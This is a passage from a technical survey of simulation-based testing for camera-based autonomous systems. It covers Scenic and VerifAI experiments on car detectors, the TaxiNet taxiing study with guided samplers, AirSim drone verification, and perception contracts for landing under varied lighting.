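| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, but close and with the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
| Position and model, but close | 58.6% |

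Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the background mattered least. The conclusion about the background is shaky, because with model and colour already varying, precision dropped from 80.3% to 61.3% when the background varied too. The original location may therefore have been easier than most.

The group then replaced a tenth of the 4,000 training images with new ones and tested the retrained networks on 400 ordinary images.

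| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Training the detector on altered copies of one failure made it worse, presumably because it adapted to that one picture. Training it on images generated from a description of the general situation improved its precision but lowered its recall by 1.1 points. The lower recall would matter more for safety if the extra missed cars were in the vehicle's path. Precision and recall can't show whether they were, because a missed car 8 m ahead counts the same as one 80 m away, whereas a perception contract would treat the two differently.

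### Learning where the detector fails

In the third experiment, people who had seen earlier results guessed which variations to try. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They trained squeezeDet on 10,000 images and wrote Scenic programs for four awkward traffic situations. They then rendered 950 new images from each program in the same game, ran squeezeDet on them and labelled every result correct or incorrect. Next, they used a learning algorithm to search for rules that predict the label from the weather, the time and each car's model, colour, position and heading. Finally, they added the best rules to the programs as constraints and generated 500 new images from each program whose constraints were meant to produce failures.

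They tried to find rules with decision trees and with a method called anchors. Decision trees split the whole collection of scenes step by step. The anchors method starts from a single scene and looks for conditions under which similar scenes nearly always get the same label. It needs labels for far more scenes than the group could render efficiently, so they trained a surrogate, a random forest that predicts the label from the scene's features without an image.

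The table gives the most successful failure rule for each situation. Pranger, Patriot, Ninef and Baller are car models in the game.

| Situation | Failures before | Rule | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts across a traffic island | 34.7% | A Pranger at most 8.84 m away, with an x coordinate of at most −200.76 | 87.2% |
| One car partly hides another at a T-junction | 27.7% | First car less than 11.3 m away, after 7:30, any weather except "neutral" | 44.9% |
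| Three cars merge, with the sun low ahead | 38.3% | "Neutral" weather, before 8:00, first car's heading at most 218.08 degrees, third car's red value at most 95 | 83.4% |
| The nearest car cuts in while an oncoming car strays over the centre line | 10.4% | First three cars a Patriot, a Ninef and a Baller, with the first and third in certain colour ranges | 57.3% |

The rules for success produced smaller gains, partly because they started from higher rates. For the traffic island, requiring an x coordinate equivalent to a distance of more than about 11 m raised the share of correct results from 65.3% to 89.4% on separate test images. At the T-junction, requiring a distance of at least 11.3 m, the same time and weather limits as in the failure rule, and one of eight car models raised it from 72.3% to 82.3%. In the merging scenes, requiring the first car to have a red value of at least 74.5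 and a heading of at least 220.3 degrees raised it from 61.7% to 79.4%. In the fourth situation, restricting the first car to eight models raised it from 89.6% to 96.2%.

In two of the four situations, the detector did worse when the car was close and the vehicle had the least time to avoid it, as in the failure Fremont and colleagues had examined. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive because a close car fills more of the picture.

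How useful such a rule is for a safety argument depends on the label. Kim and colleagues counted an image as correct if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeded 0.8:

F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (2 × correct boxes + false boxes + missed cars)

With one car in the scene, a single extra box lowers the score to 2/3, and the image counts as a failure. If the detector misses one of four cars and makes no other mistake, the score is 6/7 (0.86) and the image passes, even if the missed car is the one cutting in. Labeling each image by whether the detector meets a contract would leave the rest of the method unchanged, but it could produce quite different rules.

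The fourth rule also shows how small a region of failures can be. If models and colours are uniform and independent, only about one scene in 180,000 from the original program meets it. (The paper gives the rule's coverage of the feature space as 87.1%, which can't be its share of the scenes.) The 950 training images can hardly have contained more than one example, so the surrogate must have generalised to the rest of the region, and the new images confirmed that failures were common there. But a rule this narrow misses nearly all failures. In general, the failure rules found so few of the failures in the test images, sometimes none, that the group judged them only on new images.

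Success also depended on the method. The group compared four, using trees and anchors, each with and without information from inside the network, and the table shows the best result for each situation. In the fourth situation, the worst method produced a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the rate before narrowing. Information from inside the network gave the best failure rule only at the T-junction, so a tester without access to it could have found the best rule in the other three situations.

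The game may have caused part of the trouble at the T-junction. It added pedestrians near the camera that were not in the Scenic program, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The scene description did not include these pedestrians, so no rule could mention them. Scenic's description supplies complete ground truth only if the simulator adds nothing to the scene. The game also did not expose its lane data. In supplementary material, Kim, Gopinath and colleagues explain that they could therefore only place cars relative to other cars, which made the programs harder to read. They had also fixed the camera's position and heading in each situation, so a condition such as "x coordinate at most −200.76" is meaningful only at that location on the map.

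### What the fixed distribution leaves out

A plain Scenic program draws every scene from the same distribution, whatever the earlier results. At three seconds per image, it would need about six days on average to produce one scene that meets the fourth rule. The narrowing by Kim and colleagues does use earlier results, and they suggest repeating it, but it uses pass/fail labels instead of a margin. Since version 2, a program can also let an outside search algorithm set chosen parameters.

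That version, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues described in 2022, also added moving objects. A car can have a behaviour, such as waiting until `ego` comes within 15 m and then pulling out. The group demonstrated this in CARLA with a vehicle turning right while another car runs a red light. The safety property required the two to stay more than 5 m apart. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, about 21% and 17% violated the property, mostly when the cars were 15 to 25 m apart as the light changed. The tested vehicle had no perception module, so every violation came from its planning and control.

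*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) introduced three-dimensional scenes to Scenic. According to Scenic's list of changes, version 3 also models the exact shapes of objects and traces rays to decide whether one hides another, whereas earlier versions used bounding boxes. This makes constraints such as `ego can see parked` much more trustworthy for camera tests. In 2025, the driving library still treated roads as flat, so an overpass looked like two overlapping roads.

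Scenic's current release, 3.1.1, came out on 7 May 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages. In September 2025, Scenic's *Supported Simulators* listed interfaces to CARLA, Grand Theft Auto V, the driving simulator LGSVL, the robot simulator Webots and the flight simulator X-Plane, along with a simple built-in physics simulator. Scenic's release notes for version 3.1.0 also list MetaDrive, another driving simulator, and an experimental way to define sensors such as cameras within Scenic for CARLA and MetaDrive.

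AirSim is not on the list. The maintainers mentioned a prototype interface to it in 2025, but there appears to be no maintained one, and UCSC OSPO's project page for 2026 names only two driving simulators, AWSIM and CarMaker, as candidates for new interfaces. A tester who wants to render Scenic's scenes in AirSim would have to revive the prototype or write a new interface. A new interface would need a library of the objects and terrain that AirSim offers and a program that converts each scene into AirSim's format.

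## Aircraft taxiing: searching a flight simulator with feedback

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) linked Scenic to outside search algorithms in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They tested TaxiNet, a Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera. Boeing built it as a simple prototype for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and did not intend to deploy it. Using VerifAI, the toolkit from the orange-car experiment, they found failures, traced the causes, retrained the network and measured its performance again.

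### The aircraft and its safety property

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Cross-track and heading error describe the actual state of the aircraft, while the network's estimation error is the difference between its estimate and the actual value.

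Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic, this is

□ (|c| ≤ 1.5)

where c is the actual cross-track error in metres and □ means "always". The margin of a run is the smallest value that 1.5 − |c| takes at any moment.

Many of the test runs started up to 8 m from the centreline, so they would have failed immediately. For these, the group used a weaker property:

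◇[0,10] □ (|c| ≤ 1.5)

At some moment in the first 10 seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the line, and from then on it must stay there. Since "eventually" takes the highest value and "always" the lowest, the margin of a 30-second run is

ρ = max over t from 0 to 10 of [ min over u from t to 30 of (1.5 − |c(u)|) ].

This looks worse than it is. A later t leaves fewer moments for the minimum to cover, so the minimum can only rise or stay the same, and t = 10 always gives the maximum. The margin is therefore 1.5 minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the line during the last 20 seconds. Here are two invented runs, with the distance in metres at five moments that include the greatest distance after 10 seconds:

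| Run | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |

Run A passes although it starts far from the line, and run B fails although it starts close to it.

This margin depends on the aircraft's path, not on the error in the estimates, so the TaxiNet study searched for system violations without a perception contract.

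### Four thousand random runs

In each test, VerifAI's sampler picks the scene parameters and sends them to a small program inside X-Plane. X-Plane renders the camera images and models the aircraft's motion while TaxiNet steers for 30 seconds. A monitor computes the margin, and VerifAI stores it in a table with the parameters.

The scene had six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting point along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
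| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m either side |
| Starting heading | up to 30 degrees either way |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

Rain levels started at 25% because X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below that, and rainy runs used only cloud types that can produce rain. The group chose starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. They had also tried varying a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

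Boeing provided the network without saying which images it was trained on, so the Berkeley team couldn't target known gaps in the training data. After drawing conclusions from the first round of experiments, the team learned the training settings, trained its own copy of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from the second round, which agreed qualitatively with the first.

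In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker property 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Almost half the runs failed, so random sampling was enough to find failures without a guided search. These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary taxiing, because an aircraft rarely begins 8 m off the line and pointing 30 degrees away from it, and the program was as likely to start a run at dawn as at noon.

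### Tracing the causes

Because there were only six parameters, the group could look for causes by plotting the margin against each one. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, which the group attributed to dim light. It also failed more often when the aircraft started far from the line or at a steep angle.

Performance was much the same along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered off completely. The median margin there fell as low as −32, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 33 m from the centreline. This happened because, according to the airport map, another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and the simulated images did not show the centreline or the edge markings clearly there.

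The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Brightness couldn't be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. When the group compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

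To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using a Halton sequence to spread the times evenly. They ran the series twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon in the normal run, and these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. This is much better evidence than a correlation in a plot, and it is hard to get outside a simulator because nobody can remove a real aircraft's shadow without changing the sunlight.

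### Replacing the network with the truth

To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, the group repeated the failed runs, but gave the controller the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the property, so the group attributed all the failures to the network's estimates.

The same substitution works for any system with a separate perception module, as long as the simulator supplies the ground truth. But it doesn't prove that the controller is as good as it could be. A controller that reacted less sharply to a sudden jump in the estimate might have avoided failure in some of these runs with the same network. The substitution also doesn't identify which estimate caused the failure. To find it, a tester would have to check each image of the run against a perception contract, and the first violation would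 be the natural place to start.

### Retraining the network

The group first retrained TaxiNet on new scenes drawn from the program they had used for testing. They took one image from each scene and kept the number of images and the training settings the same as before. They also trained a second network on scenes chosen with a Halton sequence instead of at random.

Both networks still had trouble at the crossing, so the group wrote a modified program for a third network. The program put 50% of the starting points between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from 20%, and 35% in the first 400 m, where the retrained networks were also weak.

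| Training images | Met the property | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the crossing and the start | 86% | 0.5% |

The dependence on time of day and clouds disappeared after the Halton retraining. At the crossing, the third network rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the line. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two retrained networks.

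Most of the improvement came from replacing the original images with ones that covered the whole range of conditions. Because the test scenes came from the same program as the new training scenes, a large gain is expected, and it might be smaller at another airport. The one-point difference between random and Halton scenes is within the noise of about 4,000 runs. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in the share of runs that left the runway exceeds that noise, although a second network trained on random scenes could have performed differently. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

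### Letting a search algorithm choose the scenes

The group wrote the modified program by hand because the plots had already shown where TaxiNet failed. They then linked Scenic to VerifAI's samplers to test whether a search could find those places automatically.

To use the link, a tester writes `VerifaiRange(0, 2000)` instead of `Range(0, 2000)`. According to Scenic's source code, the outside sampler receives the previous scene's score and picks values for all parameters marked this way. Scenic then draws everything else as usual. A program can therefore leave the colours of two cars to chance while a search controls the distance between them. If the scene breaks one of the program's constraints, Scenic does not run the simulation, so there is no margin to report. It instead returns a score of 1, which does not affect the cross-entropy sampler because that sampler updates only on failures.

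The group used cross-entropy sampling. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe it in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* as adaptive importance sampling, which gradually shifts its draws towards the events of interest. The name refers to a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. VerifAI's version, as Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and gives each bucket a probability. Failures raise the probability of the buckets they came from.

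In an invented example, the runway has five stretches, each with a starting probability of 0.2. After 100 runs, a simple update sets each stretch's new probability to half its old one plus half its share of the failures.

| Stretch | Chance of failure | Failures in first 100 runs | Probability after one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 400–800 m | 10% | 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
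| 800–1,200 m | 10% | 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 50% | 10 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 10% | 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The fourth stretch produced 10 of the 20 failures, so its new probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. In the second round it gets 35 of the 100 runs and produces an even larger share of the failures, which raises its probability to 0.51. The expected number of failures per 100 runs rises from 20 in the first round to 26 in the second and 32 in the third. The first stretch's probability falls, although failures are twice as common there as in the three safest stretches. A search like this tends to settle on one kind of failure.

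Fremont and colleagues ran the search on the network they had retrained with random scenes. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned 79% of the probability to starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to those between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% to the first 200 m. All other distances together got about 1%. The plots showed the retrained networks doing worst in the first three ranges, so the search had found the crossing and the weak start without using a map or a plot.

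VerifAI keeps a separate list of probabilities for each parameter, so it can't represent a failure that depends on a combination of parameters. This weakness hardly showed on this runway, but the original TaxiNet's failures illustrate it. The network did badly under dark clouds at 8 am and under a clear sky at 2 pm. A sampler that learned to favour both hours and both kinds of sky would also test clear mornings and cloudy afternoons, where the network did better.

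The other weakness is that if the sampler learns only from negative margins, it treats a near miss the same as a comfortable pass and draws at random until it finds the first failure. That did no harm with a network that failed in 18% of random runs, but it would with one that failed in one run in 100,000. A tester can raise the threshold so that small positive margins count too. The textbook form of the method instead learns from the lowest-scoring few percent of each batch, even if none of them fail.

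### Training on the failures the search found

Once a search can produce failures at will, it seems obvious to add them to the training set. The group took the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training and validation sets by a fifth, and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. (The validation set contains the images used to judge progress during training.) They tried three kinds of extra images:

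| Added images | Met the property |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| More random scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Scenes from 1,350–1,550 m only | 73% |

More random scenes helped a little, the failures from the search made no difference, and images of the crossing made the network considerably worse.

The paper doesn't explain the drop to 73%. The extra images raised the crossing's share of the training set from a tenth to a quarter, but that alone may not explain the drop, because the program behind the 86% network also placed a quarter of its scenes in the same 200 m. That network, however, was trained from scratch, with many extra images from the start of the runway and a validation set of ordinary random scenes. The 73% network continued from an existing one, and its validation set included the extra crossing images, so training may have favored improvement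 at the crossing even as the network got worse elsewhere. Whatever the cause, images that reveal a network's violations don't necessarily improve it when added to the training set. Telling these explanations apart would take a few more training runs.

Failures that retraining can't remove can still be used to train a monitor. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) trained one on simulated runs to predict when the aircraft will stray too far under TaxiNet's control, so that a safe controller can take over. One version of the monitor uses the clouds, the time of day, and the starting position and heading. Another also uses the aircraft's current position.

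### VerifAI's samplers since then

The *Search Techniques* section of VerifAI's documentation lists three samplers that use feedback: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. It omits the multi-armed bandit sampler, which Viswanadha and colleagues added in 2021 to keep the search from settling too early.

The name comes from a gambler who has to choose among slot machines with unknown odds. Each bucket is a machine, and a failure is a win. After t runs, the sampler picks the bucket with the highest value of

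Q = (share of runs in the bucket that failed) + √(2 ln t / number of runs in the bucket).

The second term is large for buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has had 40 runs with 20 failures and another has had 5 runs with 1 failure. The first scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler picks the second.

Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers on seven driving scenarios in CARLA, with 30 minutes for each. The bandit found slightly fewer failures than cross-entropy sampling, but they were more varied. Running five simulations at once allowed 2.7 to 5 times as many tests in the same time.

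They also let testers rank several properties by importance. In one experiment, the tested car had to stay at least 5 m from each of five other cars at a junction. The cross-entropy sampler never found a failure when only a run that broke all five rules counted as one. The bandit sampler, which builds up from runs that break some of the rules, found runs that broke all five, provided it had a ranking and ran five simulations at once. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke at most four.

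*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 19 driving rules, from avoiding pedestrians to passenger comfort. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With three rules in strict order, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so a run that breaks only the top rule scores 4, which is worse than the 3 for a run that breaks both of the others. The default ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of drives about 81% of the time, close to the rate of about 84% at which a typical annotator agreed with the majority.

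The group then tested two driving programs in 227 Scenic scenarios, using the bandit sampler to choose 30 runs of about 20 seconds each per scenario. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs broke at least one rule. These rates include runs that broke only a minor rule, and the results include no random baseline to show what the guidance contributed. The score also depends only on which rules a run breaks, so near misses do not guide the search.

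*Falsification of Driving Systems*, the manual for the ScenicRules benchmark, offers a choice of random, Halton, cross-entropy and bandit sampling. Its example settings use five buckets and a threshold of zero. A tester looking for rare failures should probably reconsider that threshold first.

### What "TaxiNet" means now

TaxiNet has become a standard test case, but the name now refers to several networks. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one with 24 layers. A separate line of work began with *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), whose network has three hidden layers with 32 units in total and takes runway images of 8 by 16 pixels. Its designers kept it small partly so that a verification program could analyse it quickly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception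 Agents* (2025) uses a third network, which takes colour images of 240 by 320 pixels. A result for one of these networks may not hold for the others. For example, a shadow that caused errors in Boeing's network might barely be visible in an image of 8 by 16 pixels.

Some newer tests change the pixels rather than the scene. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to the small camera images used by an aircraft that starts 5 m off the centreline. After 100 m of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft is back within 1 m of the line is below the required 90%. *GUARDIAN* (2026) shows that deliberately chosen pixel changes can push an aircraft out of its safe region. Neither result is much evidence of how an aircraft would behave on dim mornings or at runway crossings.

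*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to prove properties of the system instead of searching for failures. One method replaces the camera and network with a table of how often the network mistakes each position for another, then calculates the probability that the aircraft fails. The accuracy of the result depends on the images used to build the table, and if none of them show a runway crossing, the result can't account for the effect of one.

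*Assumption Generation* leaves out the network and computes which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. From these, a tester can extract conditions that link the true position to the estimate. Mitra and colleagues compare these conditions to perception contracts. The 2020 search lacked such conditions, which would let a fuzzer check TaxiNet one image at a time instead of simulating 30 seconds of taxiing. But the analysis divides positions and headings into a few coarse classes, so it shows whether each estimate is acceptable without providing a fine-grained margin to guide the search.

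Another approach trains a surrogate model to generate the camera images, so that a verification program can analyse the whole loop. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents such a surrogate for taxiing. It reproduces unseen images more faithfully than earlier surrogates with up to 130 times as many parameters. Its adjustable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, whereas the earlier surrogates used random numbers with no direct meaning. The paper applies its verification procedure only to a second test case, emergency braking, where uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs before the computationally heavier analysis began.

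Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* that TaxiNet estimates the offset from a straight centreline but can't tell where on the airport the aircraft is. Their system picks out centrelines, stop lines and pavement in the camera image and matches them to a map. On 60 simulated drives in X-Plane, its median error was 0.07 m across the direction of travel and 1.95 m along it. Medians reveal little about rare failures, and nobody appears to have run a guided search against the system yet. The system also combines a sequence of images with speed and heading from other sensors, so a perception contract for single images wouldn't cover it.

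## Drones and landing aircraft: AirSim and tests across light and weather

TaxiNet estimates one distance and one angle. An aircraft in flight also has a height and can pitch and roll, so its perception module can make more kinds of error and a tester has more to vary. Research on flight uses three approaches: searching for collisions, proving that a controller avoids unsafe states, and finding the light and weather in which a perception module is good enough.

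### What AirSim gives a fuzzer

*AirSim* (Shah, Dey and colleagues, 2017) describes a plug-in for the Unreal game engine, written at Microsoft Research. Unreal draws what the drone's camera would see, along with a depth map and a map of which object each pixel belongs to. AirSim's own physics engine calculates the drone's motion from propeller thrust, drag and gravity, and can update it 1,000 times a second. A program connected to AirSim can read the drone's exact state and send it commands. Later versions added commands that set the time of day and the amount of rain, snow, fog or dust.

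To test a single image, a fuzzer places the drone at a chosen position and angle, sets the fog, requests the image and compares the module's estimate with the drone's actual position. Only closed-loop tests need the physics engine.

Shah and colleagues checked AirSim's physics by sending the same commands to a real quadcopter and a simulated one. The two tracks were never more than 1.47 m apart on a circle of 10 m radius, and never more than 0.65 m apart on a square with 5 m sides. The accelerometer readings matched much less closely. In flight, the real readings had over 5,000 times the variance of the simulated ones, probably because running motors shake the frame and AirSim didn't model that.

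The AirSim paper makes no such comparison for the images, which matter most for perception tests. It acknowledges that AirSim reproduces only the camera flaws Unreal already offers, and lists better noise and lens models as future work, along with collisions, ground contact, stronger wind effects and the loss of GPS signal near obstacles. A module that fails because of sensor noise could therefore pass every test in the 2017 version.

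Microsoft has since archived the original AirSim. Its successor, Project AirSim, is open source, and CARLA-Air (2026) combines AirSim's drones with the driving simulator CARLA.

### Searching for flights that hit something

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, presents AIRVERIF, a tool inspired by AirSim but not built on it. They built their scenes in the 3D design program Blender and drew the images with a much simpler renderer. The drone follows a road lined with tree-like obstacles. Its network takes an image of 49 by 49 pixels and outputs "turn left", "go straight" or "turn right". The network doesn't estimate the drone's position, so no perception contract applies, and the search looks for system violations.

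AIRVERIF relies on the camera having a limited number of pixels. The renderer builds each image from triangles, and the image depends only on which pixel each corner of each triangle falls into. With this camera, a pixel covers about 15 cm at a distance of 10 m, so the drone can move sideways by up to 15 cm before a corner 10 m ahead changes pixel. As long as no corner changes pixel, the image stays the same and the network gives the same command. Habeeb and colleagues call a set of positions that produce the same image an image-invariant region, which is unrelated to the invariant of a safety proof. With many corners in view, the regions are much smaller than 15 cm, but each still contains infinitely many positions that the tool can treat as one.

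The tool splits the starting region, typically a cube with 1 cm sides, into image-invariant regions. It moves each region as a block according to the network's command, splits it again at its new position, and continues until the block hits an obstacle or passes the end of the course. If no block hits an obstacle, every flight from the starting cube is safe. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a second version groups regions that lead to the same command. That version reached a verdict in every scene, although in one it could prove only a quarter of the cube safe.

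To find collisions quickly, a third version explores the most dangerous regions first. It gives every point in the scene a value, the sum of 1/distance over the obstacles nearby, and computes the direction in which this value rises fastest. A region's priority is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one the network commands. A drone heading straight for a lone tree scores 1, and one that turns 30 degrees away scores 0.87. The tool records each collision and keeps searching, because the aim is to collect many spatially distinct unsafe flights for retraining the network.

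Habeeb and colleagues compared this search with ordinary simulated flights from random points in the same cube, ranked by the same priority, so any difference in results should come mainly from the regions. Each method had 30 minutes per scene.

| Scene | Collisions, simulated flights | Collisions, regions | First collision, simulated flights | First collision, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scenes with rare collisions | 0 in each | 1 to 12 | none | 27 to 709 s |
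| Scene 18 | 23 | 8 | 1 s | 357 s |
| Scene 19 | 15 | 3 | 1 s | 97 s |

Plain simulation found more collisions than the search in scenes where they were common, and found the first one almost immediately, but it found none where they were rare. The search's extra computation is useful only for failures that random flights miss. A tester doesn't know in advance whether collisions are common in a scene, but in scenes like 18 and 19, running plain simulation for a few minutes before the search would show this.

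The method also depends heavily on simple scenes. The largest had 786 edges, the obstacles never moved and the camera always pointed the same way. Light and weather didn't vary, so all these collisions depend on where in a 1 cm cube the drone started. A follow-up paper by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, computes one "interval image" that represents all the images visible from a region, so the tool doesn't have to generate them one by one.

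### Proofs about a drone in AirSim

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AirSim in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. Their drone hovers in front of an obstacle and must fly past it using its camera. They recorded 20,000 images, each with the drone's position and orientation, then trained a generator to produce a 64 by 64 greyscale image from a state and ten extra numbers. The extra numbers represent everything the state leaves out, such as lighting.

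A verification program then takes one starting state and calculates bounds on where the drone could go within K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take. Ma and colleagues repeat this for N randomly drawn starting states. If the program verifies V of them as safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

They used N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes the second term 0.03. If the program verified 1,900 of the 2,000 states, the guarantee would be 92%. The approach is "semi-probabilistic" because it samples the starting states but covers the worst case for the image.

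Here the guidance is used to train the controller rather than to find bugs. The training program keeps a queue of starting states whose safety is hard to verify, much as a fuzzer keeps promising seeds, and draws part of each batch from it. It favours states from which the drone's possible paths spread quickly towards the limits. The resulting controller had higher guaranteed safety probabilities than those produced by the methods Ma and colleagues compared it with. One of those methods, which tries to verify the controller for every possible image, failed to train.

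The guarantee depends on the assumption that the generator can closely match every real image. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the best match to each test image, but they report the average error, while the assumption concerns the worst case. The safety limits they describe for the drone are loose, requiring an altitude between 0.2 and 15 m and roll and pitch of at most 1.2 radians (69 degrees). Avoiding the obstacle was part of the task, but they don't list it among the verified properties.

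### Landing: from a contract to a set of safe conditions

In 2023, Li and colleagues studied which lighting conditions let a perception module work well enough for an aircraft to land by camera. Their algorithm, DaRePC, learns a perception contract and excludes conditions until the contract is tight enough to guarantee a safe landing.

The aircraft descends at 10 m/s along a 3-degree slope, starting about 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m up. Its state consists of three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. A U-Net network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate everything except the speed. To satisfy the safety property, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes along the approach that get smaller towards the runway. If it leaves them, it has to abort the landing.

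The tests varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians relative to the runway (about −6 to 34 degrees). Li and colleagues ran similar tests with fog and rain but didn't publish the results. According to the group's 2025 paper, these ranges were for the Gazebo simulator, which Shah and colleagues had criticised for falling behind in rendering.

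DaRePC bases its contract on the errors that the perception module usually makes, whereas the lane-keeping contracts were based on the errors that the controller could tolerate. For each true state x, DaRePC learns a centre c(x), which is the expected estimate, and a radius r(x) that covers most of the actual estimates. The contract accepts every estimate within r(x) of c(x). For example, if the aircraft is 50 m up, the module typically reports 51 m, and 91% of its reports are within 3 m of that, the contract accepts anything from 48 to 54 m.

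Li and colleagues wanted the contract to hold for at least 90% of estimates. They allowed one percentage point for sampling error, so they fitted the radius to cover 91% of the data. With ε for that allowance and δ for the accepted risk of being wrong, the number of images needed is

n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε².

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 34,500, and they used 40,000. The algorithm then works as follows:

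1. It learns a contract from images that cover the whole range of light and sun.
2. It calculates every state the aircraft could reach from a given set of starting states if each estimate could be anything the contract accepts.
3. If all these states stay inside the boxes, that starting set is safe. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm stops and returns the starting set and the conditions as a counterexample.
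4. If only some lie outside, it splits the starting set in two and discards conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth. It learns a tighter contract for the remaining conditions and returns to step 2 with each half.

In step 4, the aircraft may appear to be in danger only because the contract is so loose that the calculation includes paths the aircraft would never take. Splitting and discarding tighten the contract, and Li and colleagues prove that the loop eventually ends with a safe set of conditions or a counterexample. The proof assumes that the contract approaches the module's actual output as the conditions narrow. In a check with 80,000 images, the contracts after three and six rounds of discarding lay inside the earlier ones.

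### The light in which the landing is safe

From a small set of starting positions, between 118 and 122 m up, the algorithm found a safe set of conditions after 12 rounds. It discarded many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as one would expect. Two areas went against this pattern:

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.1 (near normal) | 0.25 to 0.4 rad | mostly poor, discarded | glare hides the points on the runway |
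| 0.4 to 0.6 (dim) | 0.25 to 0.4 rad | reliable, kept | the sun makes up for the dim light |

A tester who varied only the ambient light, with the sun at its normal angle, would have missed the glare and ruled out dim conditions that work well with some sun. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler would also have trouble here, because the failures depend on a combination of parameters.

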